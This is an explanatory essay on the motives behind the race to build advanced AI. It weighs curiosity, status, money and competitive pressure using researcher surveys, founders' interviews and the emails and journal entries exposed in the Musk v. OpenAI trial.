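# Why People and Companies Race to Build Advanced AI: Curiosity, Ambition and Fear of Competitors

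## Who builds advanced AI, and how their motives can be known

A few companies, called frontier developers, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability of the time. Several have said they intend to build AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Some of their leaders have warned that this technology could escape human control, but the companies have kept building it quickly. The usual explanations are curiosity, ambition, money and the fear that someone else will build it first. Which explanation is right matters because a company that fears a rival has less reason to spend another six months on testing than one that is merely curious.

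### The companies

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis recalled, in a message to staff that Google DeepMind later published, that many people at the time thought of general AI as "a farfetched science fiction technology". The company described itself as "on a scientific mission to push the boundaries of AI" in *DeepMind*, a profile for the industry association Partnership on AI. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its Brain research team in 2023. Facebook, now Meta, opened an AI laboratory in 2013 to do open research. In 2025 it regrouped its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs and said it aimed to give everyone a "personal superintelligence".

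OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprints the founding statement, in which the founders pledged to advance AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021 and said its purpose was research on making AI safe and reliable. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and said its aim was to understand the universe. That same year, Liang Wenfeng, who ran a Chinese hedge fund, founded DeepSeek to pursue general AI and gave curiosity as his reason, and Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in Beijing, also to pursue general AI.

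Most of the ideas behind these companies came out of universities and open industrial laboratories. *Keep the Future Human*, an advocacy essay against building human-level general AI, describes the field until about 2020 as an academic problem that people worked on largely out of curiosity, and argues that researchers are "no longer in charge of the process". Counts of models support this account of a shift, at least in where the work happens. Of the 95 models from 2025 on a list of notable models hand-picked by the research group Epoch AI, companies produced 87 and universities produced one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

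The reason is mostly cost. In 2019 OpenAI said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure let it raise that much while serving its mission. Less than four years after promising to work free of financial obligations, it created a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a limited return. The largest developers now each spend tens of billions of dollars a year. Quartz, reporting on the latest Stanford index, put private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, where government funds have added an estimated $184 billion since 2000.

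### AGI, and what makes a race

Most of these companies say their goal is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which here means AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. There is no agreed definition, as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes, and many of the proposed ones come from the companies themselves, which tend to word them to fit their own models' strengths. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites both this definition and a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which AGI would be reached only when OpenAI had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

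Small changes in wording can move forecasts of advanced AI by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others were asked when machines could take over every *occupation*, and the corresponding date was 2116, although the two descriptions are nearly equivalent. The race to AGI therefore has no agreed finish line, and a company has some freedom to announce that it has reached AGI or that nobody has.

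A race here means a contest whose reward depends on finishing before others, so each competitor's best speed depends on how fast its rivals are going. Ambition alone does not create a race. A novelist may work through the night for fame and money, but the book does not become worthless if a colleague finishes one first.

Some invented numbers make the difference plain. Suppose a company expects a new system to earn 100, and six months of extra testing would prevent accidents with an expected cost of 20. If the earnings do not depend on anyone else, the company gets 100 with the testing and 80 without it. It tests, however greedy its owners are. Now suppose that the first company to finish earns 100 and the second only 30, and that a rival will be ready in three months. Testing now means second place and 30, while skipping the tests still brings 80. The owners are exactly as greedy as before,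 and the company skips the tests. In general it does so when

W − L > c,

where W is the reward for coming first, L the reward for coming second, and c the expected loss from haste. The condition bites only if the rival would arrive during the delay: with a rival a full year behind, the company could test and still win.

The gap between W and L is the first-mover advantage, the lasting gain from being first, beyond the value of the product itself. People disagree about whether AI offers a large one. *Keep the Future Human* argues that AGI could replace workers one for one, and so capture part of the wage bill of a world economy of about $100 trillion. It also argues that military leaders fear the first country to have AGI could gain a lead nobody else could close. In August 2026, the technology columnist M.G. Siegler observed in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that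 the heads of Microsoft and Amazon had both said they were content to let others lead at the frontier, but added that this is easier to say for a company that is not there. Still, two companies that both expect a decisive advantage will hurry even if it turns out not to exist.

### Four kinds of evidence

Nobody can observe a motive directly, so it helps to separate stated motives, which people report, from revealed motives, which are suggested by choices that involve sacrifice. Motives can also be intrinsic, meaning that the reason lies in the work itself, as with curiosity, rather than in pay, rank or safety from rivals. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, classed a third of those in work as valuing their role for its own sake, with little difference between income groups. An AI researcher who professes love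 of the work is therefore describing an ordinary motive, but the claim still needs evidence, which can come from four places.

Public statements are the most plentiful evidence of motive, but they are often shaped to make the speaker look good. A founder's announcement has to please recruits, investors and regulators at once, and a noble purpose is easy to claim. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that these companies' constant claims that AGI is near are central to how they sell themselves to investors. It also distrusts statements that seem to hurt the speaker, such as an executive's warning that the product is dangerous, because talk of extreme danger also advertises extreme power. This is too strong as a general rule. A vague warning may well be good advertising, but a request for rules that would delay the speaker's own next product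 is harder to explain that way, unless the rules would hurt smaller competitors more.

Private documents are better in one respect, since the people who wrote them were not addressing the public. They have come mainly from court cases, above all Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which put the founders' early emails on the record. Disclosure is selective, however, because lawyers on each side exhibit the passages that help their case, and the friendly, boring or contradictory messages around them may never surface. An email is also an attempt to persuade a colleague or a donor. Litigation has exposed a great deal about OpenAI, far less about Anthropic, and next to nothing about DeepSeek or Moonshot.

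Surveys and interviews can reach people who never make announcements, but most of those people do not answer. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors of AI papers in the summer of 2024 and reported a response rate of 7.6%. That rate counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 sets of answers they analysed come to about 4.3% of the invitations. The response rate was 6.2% for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) and 15% for Grace and colleagues.

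How much this matters is a matter of arithmetic. If a share r of the invited people respond, and a share a of them hold some view, while a share b of the silent people hold it, then the true share is

p = r × a + (1 − r) × b.

In the O'Donovan survey, 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. Only about 4.3% of the people invited responded, and the views of the rest are unknown, so the true share could in principle be anywhere from 2% to 98%. Nobody thinks the extremes are likely, but if nonrespondents differed from respondents by only ten points, the true share would differ from 51% by almost ten points. A larger sample obtained in the same way would not correct this error.

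There are reasons to suspect such differences. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that she ignored her invitation to the Grace survey and that such surveys probably attract junior people and those keen to be heard. Grace and colleagues found people in industry less likely to take part, and 77% of O'Donovan's respondents worked in universities or research organisations. These surveys are therefore least informative about the staff of frontier developers, whose motives matter most here. Most of the questions also concern risks and forecasts rather than motives. Semafor and G42 did ask 750 American AI professionals what they want from a job, and reported that pay mattered less than the chance to work on cutting-edge projects, but G42 is an AI company with an interest in what draws recruits.

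Sacrifices such as resigning, turning down money or delaying a product can be evidence of motives, and they are harder to fake than words. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his departure in September 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported his warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Giving up a job at such a company is a sacrifice, which makes his stated reason more credible than the same words from someone who stays.

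Yet many choices that involve a sacrifice fit several motives equally well. When OpenAI and Anthropic held back models in the summer of 2026, Siegler listed the explanations in circulation. The companies might be trying to shut out competitors, rein in spending before selling shares to the public, or cope with a shortage of computing capacity. They might also be frightened by what their models could do. A choice helps distinguish between motives only if it is much more probable under one than under another. The useful cases are therefore those in which different motives would lead to different choices, such as when a researcher takes lower pay to work on a more interesting problem, or a company delays a release while a rival is about to overtake it.

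### Whose motive

Motives for building advanced AI also depend on who is building it. A researcher may care about a problem, a salary or working with clever colleagues. Founders may want these things too, but they also have to defend a mission and keep control of their company. A firm has no curiosity or fear of its own, so its "motive" means whatever its funding, contracts and board reward. Investors want a return. Siegler points out that Microsoft and Amazon each hold large stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they can profit without caring which of the two gets there first, although that is what the managers of both companies care about most.

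AI researchers as a group do not seem to be the source of the rush. In O'Donovan's survey, 29% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible and about four in ten did not, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). Grace and colleagues asked which pace of progress would make respondents most hopeful for humanity, and 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. The respondents were mostly academics, and they answered before the rapid advances of 2025 and 2026.

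A firm can race even when few of its staff want to. If nine in ten researchers at a laboratory want the whole industry to move at half speed, management can still decide only whether that one laboratory slows down. Many of the same researchers may oppose slowing down alone, because they expect a less careful competitor to take the lead. Those who would slow down anyway can leave, and applicants who mind less will replace them. The laboratory then runs at full speed, although no one has changed their mind about how fast the industry should move.

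The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of frontier developers, describes each company as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, so some people with influence share the complaint. The statement does not establish what most employees want. A copy of the list saved on 28 July (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) had 533 signatures from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, but only 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, which are far larger companies.

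## Curiosity as a reason to build AI

Several of the best-known people in AI give curiosity, the desire to find something out for its own sake, as a main reason for their work. This is easy to believe of scientists who kept working on neural networks through the decades when few others took the approach seriously. Curiosity can also make an interesting problem hard to leave alone, even for a researcher who wishes the whole industry would slow down.

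Curiosity keeps people working only if they have an open question and an experiment answers part of it before they lose heart. AI research meets these conditions unusually well. A researcher can change one component of a model, train a small version overnight and see by morning whether it predicts text better. The result often raises a question that needs a larger model. In Lily Yu's (于丽丽) interview *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that after small experiments researchers always want to run bigger ones, and that their desire for computing power never ends.

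One of DeepSeek's best-known inventions seems to have started with a single employee's interest in a problem, but it still increased competition between companies. Liang told the story in a second interview, from July 2024, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. After summarising how the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others, had developed over the years, a young researcher decided to try designing an alternative. DeepSeek formed a team around the idea and spent months getting it to work. The new design needed only 5% to 13% of the memory of the usual one. DeepSeek's costs fell, it set its prices just above them, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their own prices in response. Liang said he had not meant to start a price war.

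### What the scientists say

The most quoted admission of this motive comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who did much to develop deep learning, the method behind today's AI. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) describes a conversation between Hinton, who then worked at Google, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom after a conference at the Royal Society in London. Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research anyway, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

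The remark reflects badly on Hinton, which makes it more believable than a mission statement. It is less convincing as proof that curiosity can overcome fear, because in the same conversation he said AI would come "no sooner than 2070", a date he could not expect to live to see. He was therefore weighing a present pleasure against a distant harm.

Khatchadourian was reminded of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. At a closed hearing in 1954, Oppenheimer said that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. The US Atomic Energy Commission was deciding whether he could keep his security clearance, and it revoked the clearance, as the Energy Department's historian recounts in Breaking Energy.

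Oppenheimer was explaining why he changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 he had doubted that "the miserable thing" would work, but by 1951 a new design had made the programme "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that" (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002). His account goes further than Hinton's remark because it describes a technical advance removing an objection. But his loyalty was in question, partly because he had opposed the weapon, so a technical account of his doubts was safer for him than a moral one. Hans Bethe, another physicist from the wartime project, told the same hearing that he and his colleagues began thinking about the moral implications only when the bomb fell on Japan.

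Hinton later changed his answer. He left Google in 2023, at 75, so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the usual excuse that somebody else would have done it. He had once thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. According to the newspaper, he had also stopped paraphrasing Oppenheimer when people asked how he could work on something so dangerous. Perhaps curiosity motivates researchers less when the harm looks close. But Hinton was also near the end of his career and had less left to discover, so his case cannot show how a 30-year-old researcher would choose.

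Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind co-founder, is instead curious about the scientific questions AI could help answer. On the day he won a share of the 2024 chemistry prize, he said in an interview on the Nobel Prize's page *Demis Hassabis* (2024) that he had worked on AI all his life because he was passionate about science and knowledge. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he says that as a child he was obsessed, even haunted, by questions such as what time and gravity are, and that he has always seen AI as a tool for answering them. The interviewer, James Manyika, is a Google executive and did not press him. Still, Hassabis gave much the same account in 2015, when he told the Royal Society audience that DeepMind planned to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. His team also put its predicted structures for 200 million proteins into a free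 database.

What people are curious about affects how quickly they want more advanced AI. Someone who wonders how learning machines work can study existing models for years, but a person who wants a machine to explain gravity needs a far more capable one, and any delay in building it delays the answer.

Liang has described this motive more fully in interviews than any other head of an AI company. He told Yu in 2023 that DeepSeek would do "research and exploration" out of curiosity. For example, he wanted to test whether human thought is essentially a language process, in which case human-like AI could come out of language models. He said he probably could not find a commercial reason if he had to. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, had gone from one graphics processor to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and about 10,000 in 2021. He compared buying them to buying a piano, which makes sense if you can afford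 it and have people at home who are eager to play.

Liang was hiring at the time and said that passion was one of the few things he looked for, so the interview also served as a job advertisement. The chip purchases are better evidence of curiosity, because they came before ChatGPT made such chips an obvious investment, and acquaintances took them for a quirky hobby, according to Fortune (2025). A fund that trades by algorithm has other uses for processors, although Liang said trading alone would have needed only a few. It is less clear that curiosity led to the founding of DeepSeek, since a separate profile in Fortune (2025) describes a fund under regulatory pressure that turned towards a field the Chinese government favoured.

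By 2024 Liang was also giving a reason that had little to do with curiosity. He said in the interview that ChinaTalk translated that China had been living off other people's inventions for thirty years and should start to contribute its own.

### What scientists give up to do research

If scientists value discovery for itself, they should accept less money for jobs that offer more of it. Suppose a biologist is offered $200,000 by a firm that lets her choose and publish her research, and $240,000 by a firm that does not. If the jobs are otherwise alike and she takes the first, the freedom is worth at least $40,000 a year to her. Comparing the salaries of different people doesn't show this trade-off, because the most able scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom.

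The economist Scott Stern avoided this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing the job offers each biologist received when finishing postdoctoral training. Firms that let their scientists publish offered lower pay. This discount appeared only when he compared offers to the same person, as one would expect if differences in ability had been hiding it. However, publishing also helps scientists get their next job, so they may accept lower pay partly to advance their careers rather than for the sake of science.

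Not all scientists share the preference equally. Michael Roach and Henry Sauermann surveyed more than 400 doctoral students in science and engineering for *A Taste for Science?* (2010). They defined a taste for science as a desire for independence, publication and peer recognition, together with an interest in basic research. Students who preferred a career in industry had less of this taste and cared more about salary and access to resources. AI development now happens mostly in companies, so if the same pattern holds there, the people doing it are less devoted to pure discovery than the professors who trained them.

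For *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put similar questions to people who had completed AI-related doctorates at leading American universities, mostly between 2014 and 2018. Of the 2,325 people it contacted, 254 (11%) finished the survey. Between 64% and 70% of respondents rated each of these as extremely important in a job: opportunities for growth, colleagues and professional culture, the ability to pursue their own research interests, and interesting technical challenges. Salary and having a positive social impact were each extremely important to about half.

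This suggests that curiosity mattered somewhat more than money. Research interests and technical challenges reflect curiosity, but opportunities for growth could as easily reflect ambition. When asked what had actually decided their first job after the doctorate, with up to five choices allowed, 41% of the American citizens and 61% of the foreign graduates working in the United States chose salary. The sample also leans towards people who had already turned down industry. Universities employed 54% of the respondents, whereas CSET's own study of graduates' careers found 34% in universities and 60% in the private sector.

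The answers date from the winter of 2019–20, before the largest pay offers to AI researchers. Respondents also ranked access to computing power and data near the bottom of their list, which few people training large models would do now. The Semafor and G42 poll is more recent, but no study of frontier developers' staff in 2026 is comparable to Stern's, in which the same person weighs real offers.

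### What curiosity explains, and what it leaves out

If people build AI for the sake of discovery, expecting harm should not remove their motive. Hinton kept his in 2015, and Liang seems to be keeping his now. Minutes of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors leaked in July 2026, and *The DeepSeek Thesis*, published by ChinaTalk, points out that the dangers of AGI never came up. However, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) notes that Bloomberg has not verified the transcript, and investors and founders are unlikely to discuss catastrophe at a fundraising meeting. Curiosity also doesn't make people indifferent to risk. Hassabis, who professes as much curiosity as anyone, has called for regulation of AI.

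If curiosity drives people, they should also choose interesting problems over useful ones. DeepSeek fits this pattern well. According to the leaked minutes, it considered closing its consumer products in 2025 because it was putting so little effort into them, and Liang said his job was largely to turn down projects outside the main research. Employees spend at least half their time on work they choose themselves. Liang defended this to the investors as good business, arguing that research ideas come from idle curiosity, which pressure drives away.

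Publishing research is weaker evidence of curiosity, because someone who only wanted to know the answer could stop once they had it. DeepSeek gives away its models and publishes its methods, as a company of curious people might. Liang explains that researchers feel accomplished when others follow their work, and that openness earns the company respect. Those are rewards of reputation, and they attract recruits.

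Secrecy is even harder to explain by curiosity. In 2024, the interviewer reminded Liang that OpenAI and the French developer Mistral had both begun by releasing their models openly and then closed them. Their researchers had presumably not become less curious. Secrecy keeps scientists from showing their own results and from reading their competitors', so companies must have other reasons for it, such as protecting revenue or keeping a lead.

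Curiosity alone gives a researcher no reason to prefer a result in August to one in November, but a company that waits those months may lose a market. Stanford GSB (2026), the university's business school, reported in June that Demis Hassabis saw AI arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worried about a race to the bottom among the leading laboratories. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he gave up running the laboratory in August, in a restructuring that followed delayed models and prominent departures. He became chief scientist of Google's parent company, with a focus on long-term strategy, according to *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division* (eNCA, 2026). Whatever prompted the move, even the head of one of the world's largest AI laboratories could not choose the conditions in which it worked.

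Curiosity most clearly fails to explain the scale of spending. High-Flyer's second supercomputer cost about 1 billion yuan in 2021, which a rich man could just about pay out of curiosity. In 2024 Liang said that money had never been the problem and that he had no plans to raise any soon. Two years later DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, in its first outside funding round. Liang put in 20 billion himself, the internet company Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion, according to a Chinese article that Sinocism (2026) published in translation. Liang's own investment suggests conviction, though he could also profit from the stake he bought. The other investors have no evident reason to fund his curiosity unless they expect something in return.

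Hassabis faced the same difficulty earlier. Drawing on Sebastian Mallaby's biography, ChinaTalk recounts that Google's co-founder Larry Page told him he could spend the prime of his career gathering resources on Google's scale, or sell DeepMind to Google and start the real work at once. He sold, and later complained that headquarters treated him as just another employee. Curiosity can lead someone to start a laboratory, but frontier research soon needs money from other people, who have their own reasons for funding it.

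Curiosity also doesn't explain why so many curious people work on making models more capable rather than safer. Safety research has deep scientific questions too, such as how a trained network arrives at an answer and how to tell whether a model is concealing something. Part of the reason may be that capability research gives clearer feedback. Hassabis says his teams look for problems with an enormous number of possible solutions, enough data or a good simulator to learn from, and a clear objective to maximise. Capability research often has such an objective, since a test score shows whether the latest model is better, but there is no agreed score for how honest a model is. If this is what steers people, better measures of safety would draw some of them to safety research without any appeal to their conscience.

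Curiosity alone gives people a reason to keep working but little reason to hurry. In the simple model of the previous section, a company hurries because of the gap between the rewards for coming first and second. That gap is small for someone who only wants to know how intelligence works, because they can also learn the answer from a rival's paper. If the minutes are right, Liang's researchers rarely work overtime. But Hassabis finds nothing more thrilling than "discovering something new for the very first time", and he can't do that if a rival gets there first. Secrecy widens the gap further. Once competitors stop publishing, the surest way to learn how their next model works is to build one like it, so a company that closes its research for commercial reasons gives even people elsewhere with no commercial motive a reason to compete.

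## Ambition, status and money

Researchers who want credit for an answer have to find it before their rivals do, while those who only want to know the answer can read it in a rival's paper. Control over a powerful technology and wealth held as company shares also go mainly to those who arrive early. Each of these rewards can give people who want to build AI a reason to build it first. The fullest evidence of how these rewards influence people inside a frontier developer comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and the jury was shown the founders' emails and one founder's private journal.

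### Credit for being first

In the 1950s the sociologist Robert K. Merton described how science rewards its members. *The reward system of science* summarises his view that the purpose of science is to extend certified knowledge, and that scientists who live up to its norms receive recognition. One of those norms, which Merton called communism, treats findings as common property, so scientists who publish a result give up exclusive use of it and get credit in exchange. The credit usually goes to whoever publishes first, even if someone else reached the same result independently. In the earlier comparison of the rewards for coming first (W) and second (L), L is then close to zero.

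AI researchers who want to beat another laboratory are behaving much as scientists did long before there were billions of dollars to win. Newton and Leibniz fought over who invented the calculus. When James Watson published his irreverent memoir of the discovery of DNA's structure, some readers thought its rivalries showed that science had become unusually competitive, but the sociologist Robert Merton called that a myth. Scientists are also supposed to be disinterested, which makes them reluctant to admit how much they want recognition, so surveys that ask AI researchers what they value in a job probably understate this motive.

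Credit also helps a company attract staff. In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, Musk told his co-founders that they needed a significant result within six to nine months so that "key talent around the world" would take notice. Ilya Sutskever, the scientist they had recruited from Google, replied that the team could manage a "conventionally significant" result in that time, but that a field-altering one would be harder, riskier and slower. A laboratory that needs recognition quickly has a reason to choose conventional projects even if its scientists would rather attempt field-altering ones.

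Companies can also get credit without keeping Merton's bargain, because a demonstration can make a laboratory famous while its methods stay secret. In January 2018, co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers. He measured its standing by demonstrations, such as the program that had beaten leading players at the video game Dota 2.

### The fight over who would control OpenAI

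These emails come from OpenAI's *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), a selection the company published while Musk was suing it. They include remarks that embarrass OpenAI's founders, but OpenAI chose them to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company too.

By early 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that building AGI would take billions of dollars. In July, Sutskever estimated that the hardware would cost less than $10 billion. He said OpenAI needed to have the best results in AI every year and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". With enough funding, he wrote, it had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". A scientist who hopes for that wants a say in what happens to everyone else as well as credit, and he can have that say only if his laboratory is among the first to build AGI.

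On the night of the Dota victory, 11 August, Musk wrote that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the win "the triggering event". The founders then spent six weeks negotiating the terms of a for-profit company. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, reported that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60% of it. According to Local News Matters, a news site in the San Francisco Bay Area, one proposal gave Musk a bare majority and Brockman and Sutskever 11% each.

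In his email about the board, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He expected to have a quarter of the influence on a board that might grow to 16 people, and called that his minimum comfort level. OpenAI says he also insisted on being chief executive and told the others he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. It later added, in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), that he had talked about his children controlling AGI. These last claims are the recollections of people he was suing.

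On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, a letter that stopped the negotiation. They told Musk that the structure he wanted could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had assured them that he didn't want such control and that they could leave if he misused his position. They answered that leaving would be no protection, because a company on track to AGI would matter more than anyone in it. They also told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive was so important to him, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over.

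All of them could describe their interest in control as a defence against someone else's. According to the letter, Musk and the two signatories feared that Demis Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship" at DeepMind. The signatories then worried that Musk could do the same at OpenAI. Such suspicions make coming second seem worse. Someone who merely enjoys power loses a prize by coming second, but someone who expects the winner to rule badly also expects to live under that rule. That fear may make a person hurry more than a desire for power would.

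Yet the wish for control also slowed OpenAI down. After the talks failed, Musk proposed that OpenAI become part of his car company, Tesla, which by OpenAI's account would have brought a budget of a billion dollars right away. The others refused. Brockman wrote in his notes in November 2017 that they would have liked a for-profit company of their own, but preferred keeping the non-profit to joining Tesla. That choice is better evidence of their motives than their declarations, because they turned down money they badly needed. It suggests that they valued independence more than speed, but not whether they wanted it for the sake of the mission or for themselves.

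Their preference for a for-profit company over a non-profit is harder to interpret. A for-profit could raise the capital the mission seemed to require, and it could also make its founders rich, so either motive would have led to the same choice.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, saying he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, and started xAI five years later. Brockman had already worried in his notes about what would happen if Musk founded a competitor. Quarrels about control can speed up a race by adding competitors, since the loser often has the money and contacts to start again elsewhere.

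### Brockman's journal

During the negotiations, Brockman wrote in his journal that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", then asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Local News Matters dates the entry to August 2017, and *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) dates it to September 2017. Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) gives August 2018, which is hard to reconcile with the entry because Musk had already left the board by then.

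Musk's lawyers used the line as evidence that Brockman and Altman cared more about getting rich than about developing AI for humanity. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, testified on 4 May 2026. According to the Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion*, he said the founders had to choose between accepting Musk's terms and rejecting them to build their own company after he left. Brockman said that if he could reach a billion dollars either way, he would feel "good" and would not care which they chose. He said he had been asking which option he would be happy to get out of bed for.

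This reading of the entry is coherent. By Brockman's account, a billion dollars was the point where money would stop affecting his choice. But that implies money did affect it below that point, which is roughly what Musk's lawyers wanted to show.

Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion. He had invested no money for it and had never made a $100,000 donation he promised in 2015. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, repeatedly asked why he had not given $29 billion of it to OpenAI's non-profit. Brockman answered that he and others had built the company with "blood, sweat and tears" since Musk left. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said Brockman "hasn't really answered the question".

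WIRED's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* reports that Brockman also testified that his financial interests still came second to the mission. He pointed out that the non-profit had received less than $150 million from donors and now held a stake worth more than $150 billion. That is a serious argument that the for-profit company has been good for the charity, but it is weak evidence of why Brockman wanted one, since a person can make a charity rich while mainly trying to get rich himself. Molo's question doesn't settle what motivated Brockman either. Most people who have a fortune keep it, whatever made them start work, and if a billion dollars really was enough for Brockman, the rest of the money cannot explain why he stayed.

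Brockman wrote the journal privately, years before the lawsuit, so the entry is good evidence that he thought about becoming a billionaire while helping to decide how OpenAI should be organised. In another 2017 entry, quoted in The Republic, he wrote that flipping to a for-profit and "making the money for us sounds great and all". In a third, reported by Roytburg, he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

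A journal is much less useful for measuring how strong a motive is. People tend to write about what they have not yet decided, so a man who took the mission for granted might fill pages with worries about money and never mention the mission. Even a devoted idealist helping to design a company would probably wonder what his shares in it might be worth. And we can't tell how often money came up in the whole journal from a few lines picked out by Musk's lawyers.

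In January 2026, OpenAI said that Musk had "cherry-picked" the passages, and printed longer extracts beside the quotations from his court filing. In one of the most damaging lines, Brockman had written that if the founders said they were committed to the non-profit and became a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI says that Musk was demanding such a commitment at the time, and that Brockman was giving a reason to refuse it. On that reading, the line shows that Brockman did not want to lie. Roytburg, however, writes that Brockman and Altman had just assured Musk at a meeting that OpenAI would stay a non-profit. OpenAI denies that anyone told Musk they had accepted his terms.

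Other parts of the longer extracts help OpenAI less. Brockman wrote of Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that Musk would "correctly" say they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit without him. OpenAI's reply doesn't discuss the line about the billion dollars.

The extracts do show ambition for status, a motive that the argument about money overshadowed. Musk had told Brockman that raising billions for a non-profit was practically impossible, but encouraged him to try. Brockman wrote afterwards that if they managed it, they would have "shown him that we can outperform him even at something he's great at". Musk made such comparisons too. In December 2018 he wrote that OpenAI reminded him of Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, which he considered hopelessly behind his own SpaceX, though Bezos's ego kept him from seeing it. Sharing money or merging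 companies cannot settle this kind of rivalry, because two people cannot both outrank each other.

### The verdict

The jury never decided what had motivated OpenAI's founders, because it did not rule on the merits of Musk's case (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, its nine members unanimously found that he had sued too late (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). They concluded that when he filed in 2024, he had known about the actions he complained of for longer than the three years he had to bring his claims. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case. Musk said he would appeal (The Decoder, 2026).

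The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI's founders were motivated by greed, or what motivated Musk. OpenAI attributes the lawsuit to jealousy, regret at having left and a desire to derail a competitor. Musk wanted any damages to go to OpenAI's non-profit rather than to himself, which seems selfless. But he also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the for-profit company, and xAI would have gained from both. He could have filed the same lawsuit whether he wanted to rescue a charity or cripple a rival.

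### What shares do to the people who hold them

The letter of 20 September 2017 is better evidence of the influence of money than the journal is. In it, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had allowed "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" to drive their decisions. They said this was why they had not challenged Musk's demand for control, even though they considered who would control AGI the most important question in the negotiation. They had thought their equity was good enough and saw no reason to worry. They may have exaggerated their faults because they were apologising to their partners, but they identified a specific decision that money had affected.

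Shares can have the same effect on ordinary employees. Suppose an engineer earns a salary of $500,000 and holds shares worth $5 million. Her company considers delaying a model for six months, and investors expect a rival to catch up in that time, which would cut the company's value by 10%. The delay wouldn't change her salary, but her shares would lose $500,000, a full year's pay, so they give her a financial reason to oppose it.

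She also has a reason to fear an accident, which could make her shares worthless. But shareholders lose only what the company loses. If an accident would cost the company $1 billion in fines and lost customers and cost the public $20 billion, the share price reflects only the $1 billion. An owner who decides by the share price will therefore take risks that look foolish to outsiders, even if she estimates the odds correctly. In the model from the first section, the expected loss from haste, c, is smaller for the company than for everyone together.

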